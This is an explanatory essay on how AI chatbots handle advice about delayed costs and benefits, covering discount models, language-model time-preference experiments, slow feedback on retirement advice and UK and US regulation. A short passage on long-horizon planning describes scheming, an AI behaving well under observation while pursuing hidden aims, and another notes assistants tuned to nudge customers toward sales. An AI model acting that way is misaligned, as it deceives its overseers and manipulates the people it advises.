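# AI advice on delayed costs and benefits: short-termism, long-horizon planning and the evidence on both

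## Discounting, present bias and what an adviser can get wrong about time

An intertemporal choice is a choice between options whose costs or benefits fall at different times. People now ask chatbots about many such choices. A typical question is, "I'm 29 and have about $400 left at the end of each month. How much of it should I save?" Every dollar saved means a little less comfort this year and a little more in a retirement that starts in the 2060s. Exercise involves a similar tradeoff between discomfort today and better health later, as does climate policy, where one generation bears the costs and a later one benefits. An AI adviser is an AI system whose answer a person uses to make such a choice. It is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to produce more text.

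Around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using AI tools for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The study began by asking 1,000 Americans to write the prompts they would send: a description of their finances, a question about spending and saving, and a question about investing.

The answer to the $400 question can be wrong in two ways. Short-termism gives delayed outcomes less weight than the user would give them on reflection, so the 29-year-old spends too much and reaches 65 with too little. Excess patience gives them more weight than the user would, as when someone scrimps for thirty years to build a fortune she never wanted. To tell either error from good advice, we need a way to express how much a delay reduces an outcome's weight.

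### Three formulas for impatience

The standard model for most of the twentieth century was exponential discounting, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, trace to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. The present value V of an amount A that arrives after t periods is

V = A·δ^t

where δ is the discount factor, the share of its value that an outcome keeps when it moves one period further off. With a yearly δ of 0.95, $100 due in a year is worth $95 now, and $100 due in ten years about $60. The discount rate is the share lost per period, 1 − δ, here 5%. A high factor therefore means patience and a high rate means impatience. Papers report sometimes one and sometimes the other, so it pays to check which.

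Under this formula, every extra period of delay reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion, whether the period comes next week or in 2050. If someone compares $100 on one date with $120 a week later, delaying both by a year multiplies both values by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. An exponential discounter therefore never abandons a plan merely because the time to carry it out has arrived.

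People abandon plans constantly, and psychologists often prefer a formula that allows for it. Hyperbolic discounting gives

V = A/(1 + kD)

with the delay D in days and a single parameter k for steepness. Take $100 due in 30 days. At k = 0.013, roughly the figure for ordinary adults in a well-known experiment described below, it is worth 100/1.39, or about $72 now. At k = 0.0025 it is worth 100/1.075, about $93. That lower figure comes from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to which Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the same test. The gap widens with the delay: if the $100 is a year away, the two values are about $17 and $52.

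The hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens. At k = 0.013, the first day of waiting reduces the value by 1.3%, while a day's wait a year from now reduces it by about 0.23%. This produces changes of mind, because a short wait matters much more to people when it starts today than when it starts next year.

Economists usually get the same effect from the quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, model. It keeps exponential discounting and adds one markdown, β, on everything that is not happening now. If u₀ is the enjoyment of the present period and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later periods, total value is

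U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The model reduces to exponential discounting when β is 1. A β below 1 represents present bias, which means that a person gives what happens now more weight than steady discounting would.

Let β = 0.7 and δ = 1, so that present bias is the person's only source of impatience, and assume she spends each sum when it arrives. Offered $100 today or $120 next week, she values the $100 in full and the $120 at 0.7 × 120 = $84, so she takes the $100. If both payments are moved a year later, she discounts both, compares $70 with $84, and prefers to wait for the $120. But when the year is up, the $100 is available immediately and counts in full again, so she takes it, even though the amounts and dates haven't changed.

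Ericson and Laibson illustrate present bias with a choice between exercise and a nap. Suppose a workout costs 8 units of discomfort now and brings 10 units of health later. With β = 0.7, future costs and benefits count for 70% of their value, so working out today scores −8 + 7 = −1 and the person naps instead. Working out tomorrow scores 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, so the person sincerely resolves to do it then. When tomorrow comes, the score is −1 again. Some people foresee this and look for ways to commit themselves in advance. Others, called naive in the literature, expect to follow through. An adviser that talks to a naive user on Sunday night and again on Monday morning will hear two different accounts of what that user wants.

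Ericson and Laibson avoid the phrase "present bias" for the general pattern because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. They list several other causes that can produce it, which complicates the interpretation of everything measured with these tools. A person may doubt that the later payment will arrive, have only a vague sense of the distant future, or be tempted by cake only while it is in front of her. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who takes the $100 because the payer is unreliable has made a sensible choice, and telling her to be more patient would be bad advice.

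### Reading a rate off a list of choices

Researchers infer a person's discount rate, k, from the person's choices, and economists call the result a revealed time preference. Researchers usually ask a list of questions about whether the person would prefer a smaller sum of money sooner or a larger sum later. The best-known list is the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, or Kirby questionnaire. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age choices between $11 to $80 at once and $25 to $85 after a delay of one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they chose on one randomly drawn item. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice those of the comparison group.

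Every item has a break-even k at which the two options are worth the same. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of endoscopy patients after anaesthesia, explains the scoring with the item "$54 today or $55 in 117 days". Its break-even k is 0.00016, so only an extremely patient person would choose to wait. The item "$11 today or $30 in 7 days" is at the other end of the range, with a break-even k of about 0.25. Between them is "$25 now or $60 in 14 days", which breaks even at k = 0.1.

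The scorer finds the point where a person switches from waiting to taking the money. Someone who takes the $25 has a k above 0.1, and if she also waits a week for the $30, her k is below 0.25. If there were no items between those two, her score would be the geometric midpoint of 0.1 and 0.25, about 0.16. *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* describes the rest of the procedure, which produces separate scores for small, medium and large rewards, a geometric mean of the three, and a consistency score for how well the resulting curve predicts the person's actual answers. The consistency score deserves as much attention as k, because even a respondent who answers at random gets a k.

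A Kirby score should not be extrapolated to retirement. At k = 0.013, $100 due in 36 years would be worth 58 cents today, which would imply that hardly anyone should have a pension. Ericson and Laibson report that the yearly return people demand for waiting falls as the sums grow and as the delay lengthens. In Richard Thaler's 1981 study, the first of this type to be published, the median yearly return demanded was 20 to 30% for delays of three to five years and 40 to 345% for a delay of one month. So a Kirby score describes choices about less than $100 over less than seven months, and it is most useful for comparing respondents who answered the same items.

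AI systems pose a further problem of their own, because a chatbot cannot collect the $60. Psychologists are comfortable using imaginary money because earlier research, cited in *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, a study of college students, found that people discount real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates. But those people knew what $60 would do for them, so their results cannot establish whether an imaginary payment means anything comparable in a test of a language model.

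### Money is a poor stand-in for food or effort

The formulas concern enjoyment and discomfort, which economists call utility, but most experiments ask about cash because it is easy to measure. Ramsey saw the problem with this in 1928. Someone who can borrow at 10% should wait for any payment that grows faster than 10%, however impatient she is, because she can borrow against it and spend the money today. Her answers then reflect her borrowing rate and reveal very little about her patience. It is harder to use borrowing to change when someone eats a chocolate bar or does an hour of tedious work.

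Ericson and Laibson review an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that estimated present bias (β) separately for cash and tedious tasks. Participants showed almost no present bias about money (β = 0.97) and more about effort (β = 0.89). With food, people's choices can reverse sharply. When Read and van Leeuwen asked people after lunch to pick a snack for the same time a week later, 26% picked an unhealthy one, but 70% did when choosing on the day itself.

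Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found present bias for both money and food. They had 697 teenagers at Chinese high schools divide money, healthy food and unhealthy food between two dates three weeks apart. The students made these choices a week before the earlier date and again on that date. β was 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. This doesn't fit the idea that borrowing and saving hide people's present bias about money, because the bias should then have appeared only for food.

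Differences between the participants may explain much of the disagreement. The researchers point out that earlier studies relied heavily on students at good universities, who may have had few self-control problems. Poor teenagers also presumably have less access to credit than the borrowing argument assumes. Even in this sample, a person's present bias for one kind of reward only moderately predicted their present bias for another, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.60.

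Results based only on money questions are a doubtful guide to how an AI adviser handles other delayed costs and benefits. A language model asked to choose between $100 now and $150 in a year may recommend waiting simply because it has learned from many finance textbooks to compare the return with the interest rate. That answer gives little reason to expect the same model to press a reluctant user to exercise.

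### Own choice, imitation, recommendation and date reasoning

Researchers who ask whether a language model is short-sighted may be measuring any of four things, and readers often mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The first is the model's own choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby items to models with no assigned role and computed k as they would for a person. A chatbot has no expenses, so "choice" here means only a regularity in its answers.

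The same study also tested imitation by having models answer as a heroin user would. This raised k in Qwen3-4B from 0.0025 to 0.0041, the direction seen in real heroin users. The larger Qwen3-8B, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 items and explained that waiting might help with recovery. It had apparently drawn on stories about people getting clean. Such results matter to anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of what the system would tell a heroin user who asked for advice.

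In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's revealed time preference moves between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under future-oriented prompts. It is hard to say whether a model that has just been told to think ahead is showing its own disposition or playing a role, and the question may have no answer.

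*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) comes close to testing the recommendation a user would receive, through a small change of wording. Its prompt describes an offer of one sum now or another later and ends "What should I choose?" Choukhmane and colleagues come closer by using prompts that people had written. They sent these to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, converted the replies into amounts to save and invest, and compared the results with a life-cycle model, an economic model of how a person should spend, save and invest from first job to death. The advice implied unusually high patience, but it also relied on round numbers and rules of thumb. The implied discount factor may therefore reflect repetition of rules such as "save 20%" more than any weighing of present against future.

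Date reasoning is the ability to work out what arrives when. It depends on the time horizon, the latest moment whose consequences count in a comparison. The horizon is separate from the discount rate, because even a very patient person who needs a new roof in two years can't pay for it with money that arrives in ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by having models choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one, two or five years, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A 2025 version of Qwen3-4B picked the larger sum about half the time, largely depending on which option was listed first. Someone measuring patience would have counted those answers as patient. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made the mistake.

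The recommendation matters most to the 29-year-old with $400, and a good one requires sound reasoning about dates. The model's own choices matter to her only if they affect its advice. Finding out whether they do requires evidence beyond a questionnaire score.

### Planning for a user and planning for itself

"Long-horizon planning" also has two meanings, and people worry about them for different reasons.

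In one sense, long-horizon planning means working out distant consequences on a user's behalf. Examples include a retirement plan and, on a smaller scale, the benchmark that Mráz and Shenk use, in which a model plans a trip of several days within a budget and a list of constraints. An adviser that does this badly gives worse advice.

In the other sense, it means that a system pursues its own aims over a long time. Safety researchers worry most about the concealed form, scheming, in which a system behaves well under observation while working toward something else. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that a myopic system carries different risks from one that can scheme across long horizons. To scheme in this way, a system needs aims and a way to carry them from one occasion to the next, such as a memory or a tendency that recurs in every conversation.

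An AI doesn't need long-term plans of its own to help a user plan, as the study by Choukhmane and colleagues illustrates. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where three of the four researchers work, the study's simulated people live from age 22 to 90 and take a chatbot's advice at every age. The advice shapes their whole lives, but each query is independent, with no memory of earlier replies, so nothing persists between queries that could follow a plan of its own.

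A system that can trace consequences across decades could do so for anyone's purposes, including its own. Patience and planning skill may also be linked inside a model. Mráz and Shenk found an internal signal in Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening it made the model far more willing to wait for money, and moderate strengthening also helped its travel plans pass more common-sense checks. They caution that the signal may also reflect other contrasts, such as abstract versus concrete. Their experiments measured preferences and planning ability, and neither a low discount rate nor a good itinerary is evidence that a system has aims of its own.

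## The argument that late results weaken the checks on advice

The 29-year-old with $400 to spare each month will learn in the 2060s whether a chatbot told her to save the right amount. By then she can't go back and save more, and the model that answered her will be long out of use. That delay is the starting point of an argument that even slight short-termism in AI advisers could do serious harm. It has five premises:

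1. People judge advice about the distant future, and act on it, before they can see its results.
2. Users, developers and the market are therefore slow to correct its errors.
3. A small lean, meaning a tendency to err in one direction, adds up to a large loss over many years.
4. One model advises millions of people, so they share its errors.
5. The lean points the same way often enough to add up.

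If all five hold, an adviser could leave many people worse off than they would have chosen to be, and the proof would come decades too late to help them. The same reasoning applies to excess patience, because someone who has saved far too much also finds out late.

### Acting before the results are in

People already take money questions to chatbots. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reported a survey of 5,026 British adults. Sheldon Mills, an executive at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's regulator of financial firms, led the review at the FCA's request to study how AI could change financial services for ordinary customers. Among adults who had carried out at least one financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mainly for information or suggestions. That is far below the half of adults in the surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite, probably largely because the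 questions differed. Use was higher for debt, pensions and investments than for routine products, so people turn to AI most where results can take years to show. Among 18- to 40-year-old investors with less experience, 80% have turned to AI for help with their investments, according to *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026).

All these people have to judge an answer by what they can see when they receive it. In the survey, 75% of AI users trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. A reader can assess clarity at once, but it takes much longer to find out whether a savings target was too low.

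One objection is that people can recognise a lot of bad advice before its results arrive. If a chatbot tells someone with credit-card debt at 25% to put her spare cash into shares, anyone who compares the interest with the likely return can see the mistake immediately. A doctor can also tell that a patient shouldn't stop taking blood-pressure pills, because the results of earlier patients support that rule.

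This objection holds for blunders but is much weaker for a consistent lean in one direction, because accepted rules usually allow a range of answers. A sensible guide to personal finance might tell someone who earns $50,000 a year to save 10% of her pay or 15%. After 40 years at a 5% return above inflation, the two rates produce about $604,000 and $906,000. Neither rate would look like an error to someone who checked it against a textbook, so an adviser could favour the lower one in every conversation without breaking a rule.

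Delegating decisions to an AI would remove even the point at which a person judges the advice. One in five adults in the survey said they would definitely or probably use an AI that acted by itself within goals set in advance. Mills warns that, with such systems making thousands of small decisions, "detriment may occur before consumers are aware". These systems have much more autonomy than a chatbot that answers a question, but in both cases harm can happen before the person who is supposed to notice it does.

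### Why coding mistakes get fixed sooner

When a chatbot writes a program with a missing bracket, by contrast, the program stops within a second and prints an error message with the number of the faulty line. The user pastes the message back and gets a corrected version. The developer can run thousands of such programs overnight and train the next model on which ones worked. If a company's coding assistant keeps failing, its customers find out within days and can switch to a rival.

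None of the usual checks works well for retirement advice. The user retires once, so she can't learn by repetition. The developer can't use the outcome to repair the model, because models don't last that long. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable of their time, between late 2025 and July 2026. The market doesn't help much either, since customers can't reward the better adviser if they can't tell which one it was. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, one whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. The usual example is car repairs.

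The contrast is between fast and slow errors, and both kinds occur in both fields. Code can contain a security hole that nobody exploits for six years, and some older software will fail in January 2038, when its counter of seconds runs out. Financial advice can go wrong quickly, as when someone follows a chatbot's instructions and pays more into a tax-free account than the law allows. A developer would have to search for slow errors, because users will mostly complain about fast ones.

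Developers can test advice on simulated lives, like those in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, and see its consequences without waiting decades. This weakens the claim that correction must be slow. But the simulation depends on assumptions about wages, investment returns and how much a person cares about her old age. If its makers choose the wrong discount rate, the wrong advice will look good in the simulation.

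Human advisers face the same delay. A 50-year-old adviser who helps a 29-year-old plan for retirement at 65 will be 86 when the client retires. So the delay alone isn't a reason to distrust AI more than people. Societies have dealt with the delay in human advice by checking the advice instead of waiting for the outcome. They require exams and written records, and they make firms pay for bad recommendations.

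A British case shows how badly human advisers can fail and how those checks can help. In 2017 and 2018, thousands of members of the British Steel Pension Scheme gave up guaranteed pensions on the advice of regulated firms. The FCA later examined a sample of the files and judged close to half of the advice unsuitable. It then set up a compensation scheme without waiting to see how each member's retirement turned out. It could do this because the firms had to keep files and there was a standard for judging the advice.

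For most people, the alternative to a chatbot is no adviser at all. Mills reports that about 9% of British adults receive traditional regulated advice in a year. Savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest hold at least three-quarters of it in cash. A chatbot that suggests saving slightly too little could still leave a person far better off if she would otherwise have saved nothing. The argument from delay is therefore a reason to look for bias in a chatbot's advice and correct it, but not a reason to withhold the advice.

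### The price of a five-year delay in saving

The claim that small leans add up is easiest to test with money. Suppose someone pays P into an account at the end of each year for n years, and the account earns a real return r, the return after inflation. The final balance is

F = P·((1 + r)^n − 1)/r

With P = $5,000 and r = 5%, 40 years of saving produce about $604,000. If an adviser tells her that she can comfortably start five years later, 35 years of saving produce about $452,000. The delay reduces her contributions by $25,000 and her final balance by about $152,000.

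The whole shortfall comes from the first five payments. They would have grown to about $27,600 by the end of the fifth year, and 35 more years at 5% would have multiplied that by 5.5. She skips one-eighth of her payments and loses a quarter of her final balance. The loss depends heavily on the return, and at 3% the same delay costs about $75,000.

A loss discovered late is expensive to repair. The table shows the yearly payment that would bring her back to $604,000 if she started five years late, depending on when she noticed the problem.

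| When she notices | Years left to save | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| As she starts saving | 35 | $6,690 |
| After 15 years of saving | 20 | $9,610 |
| After 25 years of saving | 10 | $17,120 |

In the first case she needs a third more than the original $5,000. In the last she needs more than three times as much, which many people in their late fifties couldn't afford.

A serious objection to this example is that $152,000 overstates her loss. She also had an extra $25,000 to spend when she was young, which may have paid for a course or a decent flat. Comparing the two requires discounting both to the day she received the advice. With a yearly discount factor of about 0.952, which offsets a 5% return, the skipped payments and the lost $152,000 are each worth about $21,600, so she loses nothing by delaying. If she is more patient and her factor is 0.98, the skipped payments are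 worth about $23,500 and the lost $152,000 about $68,000. Whether the advice was bad therefore depends on her own discount factor.

A bias in advice does not always cause a disproportionately large loss. If an adviser always recommends saving $4,500 a year when $5,000 would be right, the saver is about $60,400 short after 40 years. That is 10% of the total, the same proportion by which she underpaid. The five-year delay costs proportionally more because it removes the payments that had the longest to grow.

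The calculations are much less certain outside finance. Exercise has no fixed rate of return, and the loss from not starting until 35 doesn't necessarily compound. Damage from smoking does accumulate, but an adviser that encouraged smoking would be departing a long way from standard medical advice. Retirement saving is close to the best case for this premise, so applying the result to diet or climate policy would require separate evidence.

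### One model and millions of clients

Independent mistakes mostly cancel out across a population. Suppose 10,000 human advisers, with one client each, independently misjudge how much their client should save each year by about $1,000, some too high and some too low. The average error across all the clients will typically be about $1,000/√10,000, or $10. If a single model advises all 10,000 clients and its answer is $500 too low, the average error is $500.

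For any one client, though, the human's $1,000 mistake is worse than the model's $500 mistake, even if many other clients share the model's. Shared errors matter for total saving across a country, and they are harder for clients to notice, because people often judge what they are doing by what others do. A woman whose colleagues all save too little, on advice from the same chatbot, will see nothing unusual in her own account.

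Human errors are also less independent than the example assumes. Advisers take similar courses and respond to similar commissions, and the British Steel files contained the same mistake many times. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree.

A person who consults several sources has some protection. The survey also suggests that most people question what a chatbot tells them. Mills classed 74% of adults as critical of AI's answers, because they don't trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Another 19% were confident and uncritical. The remaining 7%, which is several million British adults, had little confidence in using AI but were ready to trust it, and he describes them as vulnerable to over-reliance.

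A second opinion helps less if it draws on the same sources as the first. Two chatbots may have learned from much the same books and websites, and a human adviser may be using a chatbot too. Firms told Mills that they depend on a core group of American models, and he warns that firms relying on the same models may begin to behave alike, with "herding and a narrowing of consumer outcomes". He says this risk grows with scale but does not measure it.

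The order in which people get advice can also matter. Debt-advice organisations described clients who had asked a general-purpose chatbot first, received wrong information and then needed redirecting to a safer option. Mills connects this with the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps influencing people's decisions after it has been corrected. These reports can't show how common the problem is, because they come from advisers, who mostly meet people already in trouble.

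The argument tends to leave out one large advantage of scale, which is that testing makes shared errors unusually easy to fix. An auditor can ask a model the same question 10,000 times, changing only the user's age or the wording, and measure any bias directly, which no one could do with 10,000 human advisers. Once the developer has found the bias, a single update can reduce it for every future user. Shared errors are still dangerous if nobody tests for them.

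### Random errors and steady ones

The whole argument depends on the lean being steady. Suppose the saver asks a chatbot every year how much to put away, and its answer is $500 too high or $500 too low on the toss of a coin. Most of the errors cancel. At a 5% return, the typical effect on her balance after 40 years (the standard deviation) is

500·√((1.05^80 − 1)/(1.05² − 1)) ≈ $10,900

in one direction or the other. If the answer is $500 too low every year, she loses $60,400, more than five times as much. A lean that reversed itself whenever she rephrased the question would behave more like the coin.

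But many people will ask once, set up an automatic payment and forget about it. A single random error of $500 then repeats every year for 40 years and changes her final balance by the full $60,400. For her, an erratic adviser can be as harmful as a short-sighted one. Across the population, however, an erratic adviser makes some people save too much and others too little, while a short-sighted one pushes nearly everyone in the same direction.

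There are reasons to suspect that AI advice consistently favours the present. Developers train models partly on ratings that people give before they see the consequences of the advice, and pleasant advice about the present may do well in such ratings. Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Mills points out that an assistant may look neutral when its owner has tuned it for engagement or revenue, and may then nudge a customer towards a sale. Other influences push in the opposite direction, such as personal finance books, which constantly urge people to save more. Which influence is stronger has to be measured, most directly by testing how stable models' time preferences are.

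### What a regulated adviser owes a long-term client

Legal rules allow some advice to be checked before its result is known. In Britain, the FCA's suitability rules require a firm that recommends an investment to find out, where relevant, how long the client wishes to hold it. The firm must also ask about the client's attitude to risk and the purpose of the investment, and its recommendation must fit the answers. If a client needs the money for a new roof in two years, shares that may halve in value are probably unsuitable, and a reviewer can tell that from the file on the day of the recommendation.

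The delegated regulation that accompanies MiFID II, the European Union's main investment directive, contains nearly the same requirement. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and it lists the "investment time horizon" among the facts in a customer's profile. Under a 1940 law, American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first.

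Suitability rules for financial advisers cover a client's time horizon better than her discount rate. An adviser must ask when she needs her money, but no rule specifies how much weight to give her comfort at 70 against her comfort at 30. A plan that leans slightly towards either can pass the suitability test.

A British client who receives unsuitable advice can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm has collapsed, a separate compensation scheme may pay. The time limits matter when an error takes years to emerge. A client can normally complain within six years of the advice or within three years of when she knew, or should have known, that she had cause to complain, whichever is later. The second limit exists for people who discover a problem late.

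Clients of American brokers generally have to take disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's rules exclude claims once six years have passed since the event behind the claim, so the 29-year-old would have until she was 35 to file.

Even strict regulation might not cover the error in the saving example. Mills explains that a firm needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, by way of business. "Start saving in five years" does not name a product, so as a standalone remark, from a person or a chatbot, it would probably fall outside the rules on investment advice. A regulated firm that said this as part of a wider service would still have to answer for it under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

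### Chatbots and the edge of regulation

These protections mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. British law distinguishes regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, from guidance, which gives information or narrows the options. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information are currently unregulated. He added that the boundary may eventually have to move, and that this was a question for society and Parliament.

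People often want more than general information, as the personal prompts collected by Choukhmane and colleagues show. Mills sees a problem when AI recommends and a person decides, because such recommendations are likely to resemble regulated activity but may still fall outside the rules.

Some lawyers think the existing rules already apply. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the regulator's published position that users of general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are real legal complications. His best argument probably rests on the ordinary meaning of "personal recommendation". A chatbot that has been given a user's age, salary and debts, and tells her which fund to buy, seems to be making one. But the same tool also writes poems and fixes spreadsheets, so it is uncertain whether its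 provider gives investment advice by way of business.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the question within three to six months of July 2026. The review would cover how people use chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, and whether the business test applies to general-purpose tools. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026) presents this and six other recommendations as matters for the FCA's board to consider, so none was a rule when the report appeared.

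The FCA responded in October. In a speech reported in COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator would not simply expand its remit and wanted to "make the existing boundary clearer". Only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on a chatbot's advice. The Paypers reports that the FCA has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers.

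A disclaimer can inform people of the risk, and some may then look for a second opinion, but it doesn't make a slow error show up sooner. It also doesn't require anyone to ask about the client's time horizon before making a recommendation, as a suitability rule does.

Regulation becomes more likely as chatbots start to carry out tasks such as moving money or buying insurance. In November 2026 the FCA issued guidance on systems that do this, known as AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a business can't exempt itself by calling itself a technology provider, and financial advice is among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA conceded that the question is complex where a language model relies on personal context. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* notes that the guidance came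 shortly after Meta announced the British launch of Muse, an agent that can renew car insurance and make purchases.

The law is broadly similar elsewhere. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include investment advice. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who advise on securities for pay and exempts genuine publishers. The Supreme Court applied that exemption in 1985 to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. The exemption applies less clearly to a chatbot that tailors its answer to one reader's salary.

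General consumer law may offer a remedy where financial regulation doesn't. Mills cites a 2025 paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The paper found that consumer law applies to any technology, but that its effectiveness can depend on the context. A user would still have to connect a poor retirement with a conversation decades earlier, and she might no longer have a record of it.

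Protection therefore depends on who supplies the answer. If a regulated firm builds its savings tool on a language model, the firm remains responsible for the outcome, as The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains. If the same model gave the same woman the same recommendation through a general-purpose app, she would probably have no ombudsman to turn to. Regulated firms complain that they can't offer support as personal as their unregulated rivals do. Since 2026 British firms have been able to offer targeted support, which means recommendations designed for groups of people with similar characteristics. But a chatbot can respond to one person's exact circumstances with few of the duties a firm would have.

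## Which discount rate an adviser should use

An auditor checking a chatbot's savings advice for short-termism has to decide how much weight the user's later years deserve, because suitability rules don't settle this. The auditor could judge the advice by the user's current choices, their considered long-run wishes, a rate taken from experts or markets, or, for choices that affect other people, a social rate. The same advice can seem to give the future too little weight by one standard and far too much by another. Defining short-termism by what the user would want on reflection already favours the user's considered wishes, so that definition needs a defence.

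### A smoker and a spender

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 5 units of relief now and costs her 6 units of health later. She has the same present bias as the person who kept putting off exercise (β = 0.7, δ = 1). Today, she values smoking now at 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8 and smoking tomorrow at 0.7 × (5 − 6) = −0.7, so every day she smokes and plans to stop tomorrow. An adviser judged by her present choices does well to find her the cheapest cigarettes, but one judged by her long-run wishes should help her quit.

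Ericson and Laibson report an estimate of β = 0.51 and a yearly δ of 0.99, based on households' savings and credit-card borrowing. Suppose a spender with that β and δ has $1,000 in cash and a card debt at 20%, and her enjoyment is proportional to the dollars she spends. Paying off $1,000 of the debt would save her $1,200 in a year, which she values today at 0.51 × 0.99 × 1,200, or about $606, so she spends the cash. But if she is deciding now about next year's bonus, β reduces the value of both options equally, and she plans to pay off the debt.

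The same woman would put $1,000 into a pension. After 36 years at 5% above inflation it would grow to about $5,790, which she values today at about $2,060. Ericson and Laibson describe this pattern in real households, where many credit card borrowers also hold a lot of wealth they can't easily spend. An adviser inferring her discount rate would think her very impatient if it looked at her card balance and a careful saver if it looked at her pension.

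Economists disagree about which of her choices to count. A common approach sets β to 1, on the grounds that her long-run preferences persist. Another treats the person at each moment as a separate self and counts a change as an improvement only if it makes none of those selves worse off. Skipping only today's cigarette fails that test, because today's smoker loses 0.8. Giving up for good does much better, because she gains 0.7 for every later cigarette she avoids, and avoiding two outweighs today's loss.

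Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a stricter standard that never overrules a choice. Its drawback, as Ericson and Laibson note, is that it sometimes can't rank two outcomes. Other economists accept that a person's real interests can differ from what she chooses, and look for ways to identify those interests.

### Separating the wish from the lapse

The easiest way for an AI adviser to learn what a user wants is to study what she has done. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a person's goals from her actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit to show that a model can predict someone's behaviour accurately and still fail to identify what she values. If the model assumes that people act in their own best interests apart from random slips,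 it will conclude that the smoker prefers cigarettes to health. An adviser built on that model would copy her bias into its recommendations.

Their alternative is to model the person as a biased planner. In one of their examples, a simulated diner called Alice walks through a small grid of streets towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Her route therefore suggests that she set out for the café and gave in to temptation. Another diner, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

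The program models many possible diners, who differ in their preferences, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own lapses and how randomly they act. It weights each by how likely that diner would be to take the observed route. When a diner chose doughnuts on two of three trips, the program still put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A version that left out present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

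This shows that the separation is possible, but 0.59 is close to a coin toss. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) thought the diner preferred the café. Background knowledge also strongly affected how people explained Alice's detour. Those who had already seen her choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation, while those who hadn't more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better.

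The program also has a built-in standard for what the diner prefers, which is the value of each meal before discounting. This is close to setting β at 1. Someone who thinks her choice at the doughnut counter deserves equal respect would reject that standard, and more data on what she eats could not settle the disagreement.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this point. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if paired with the right planner. The smoker may want health and plan badly, want cigarettes and plan perfectly, or want to avoid cigarettes and always choose the action that least serves that aim.

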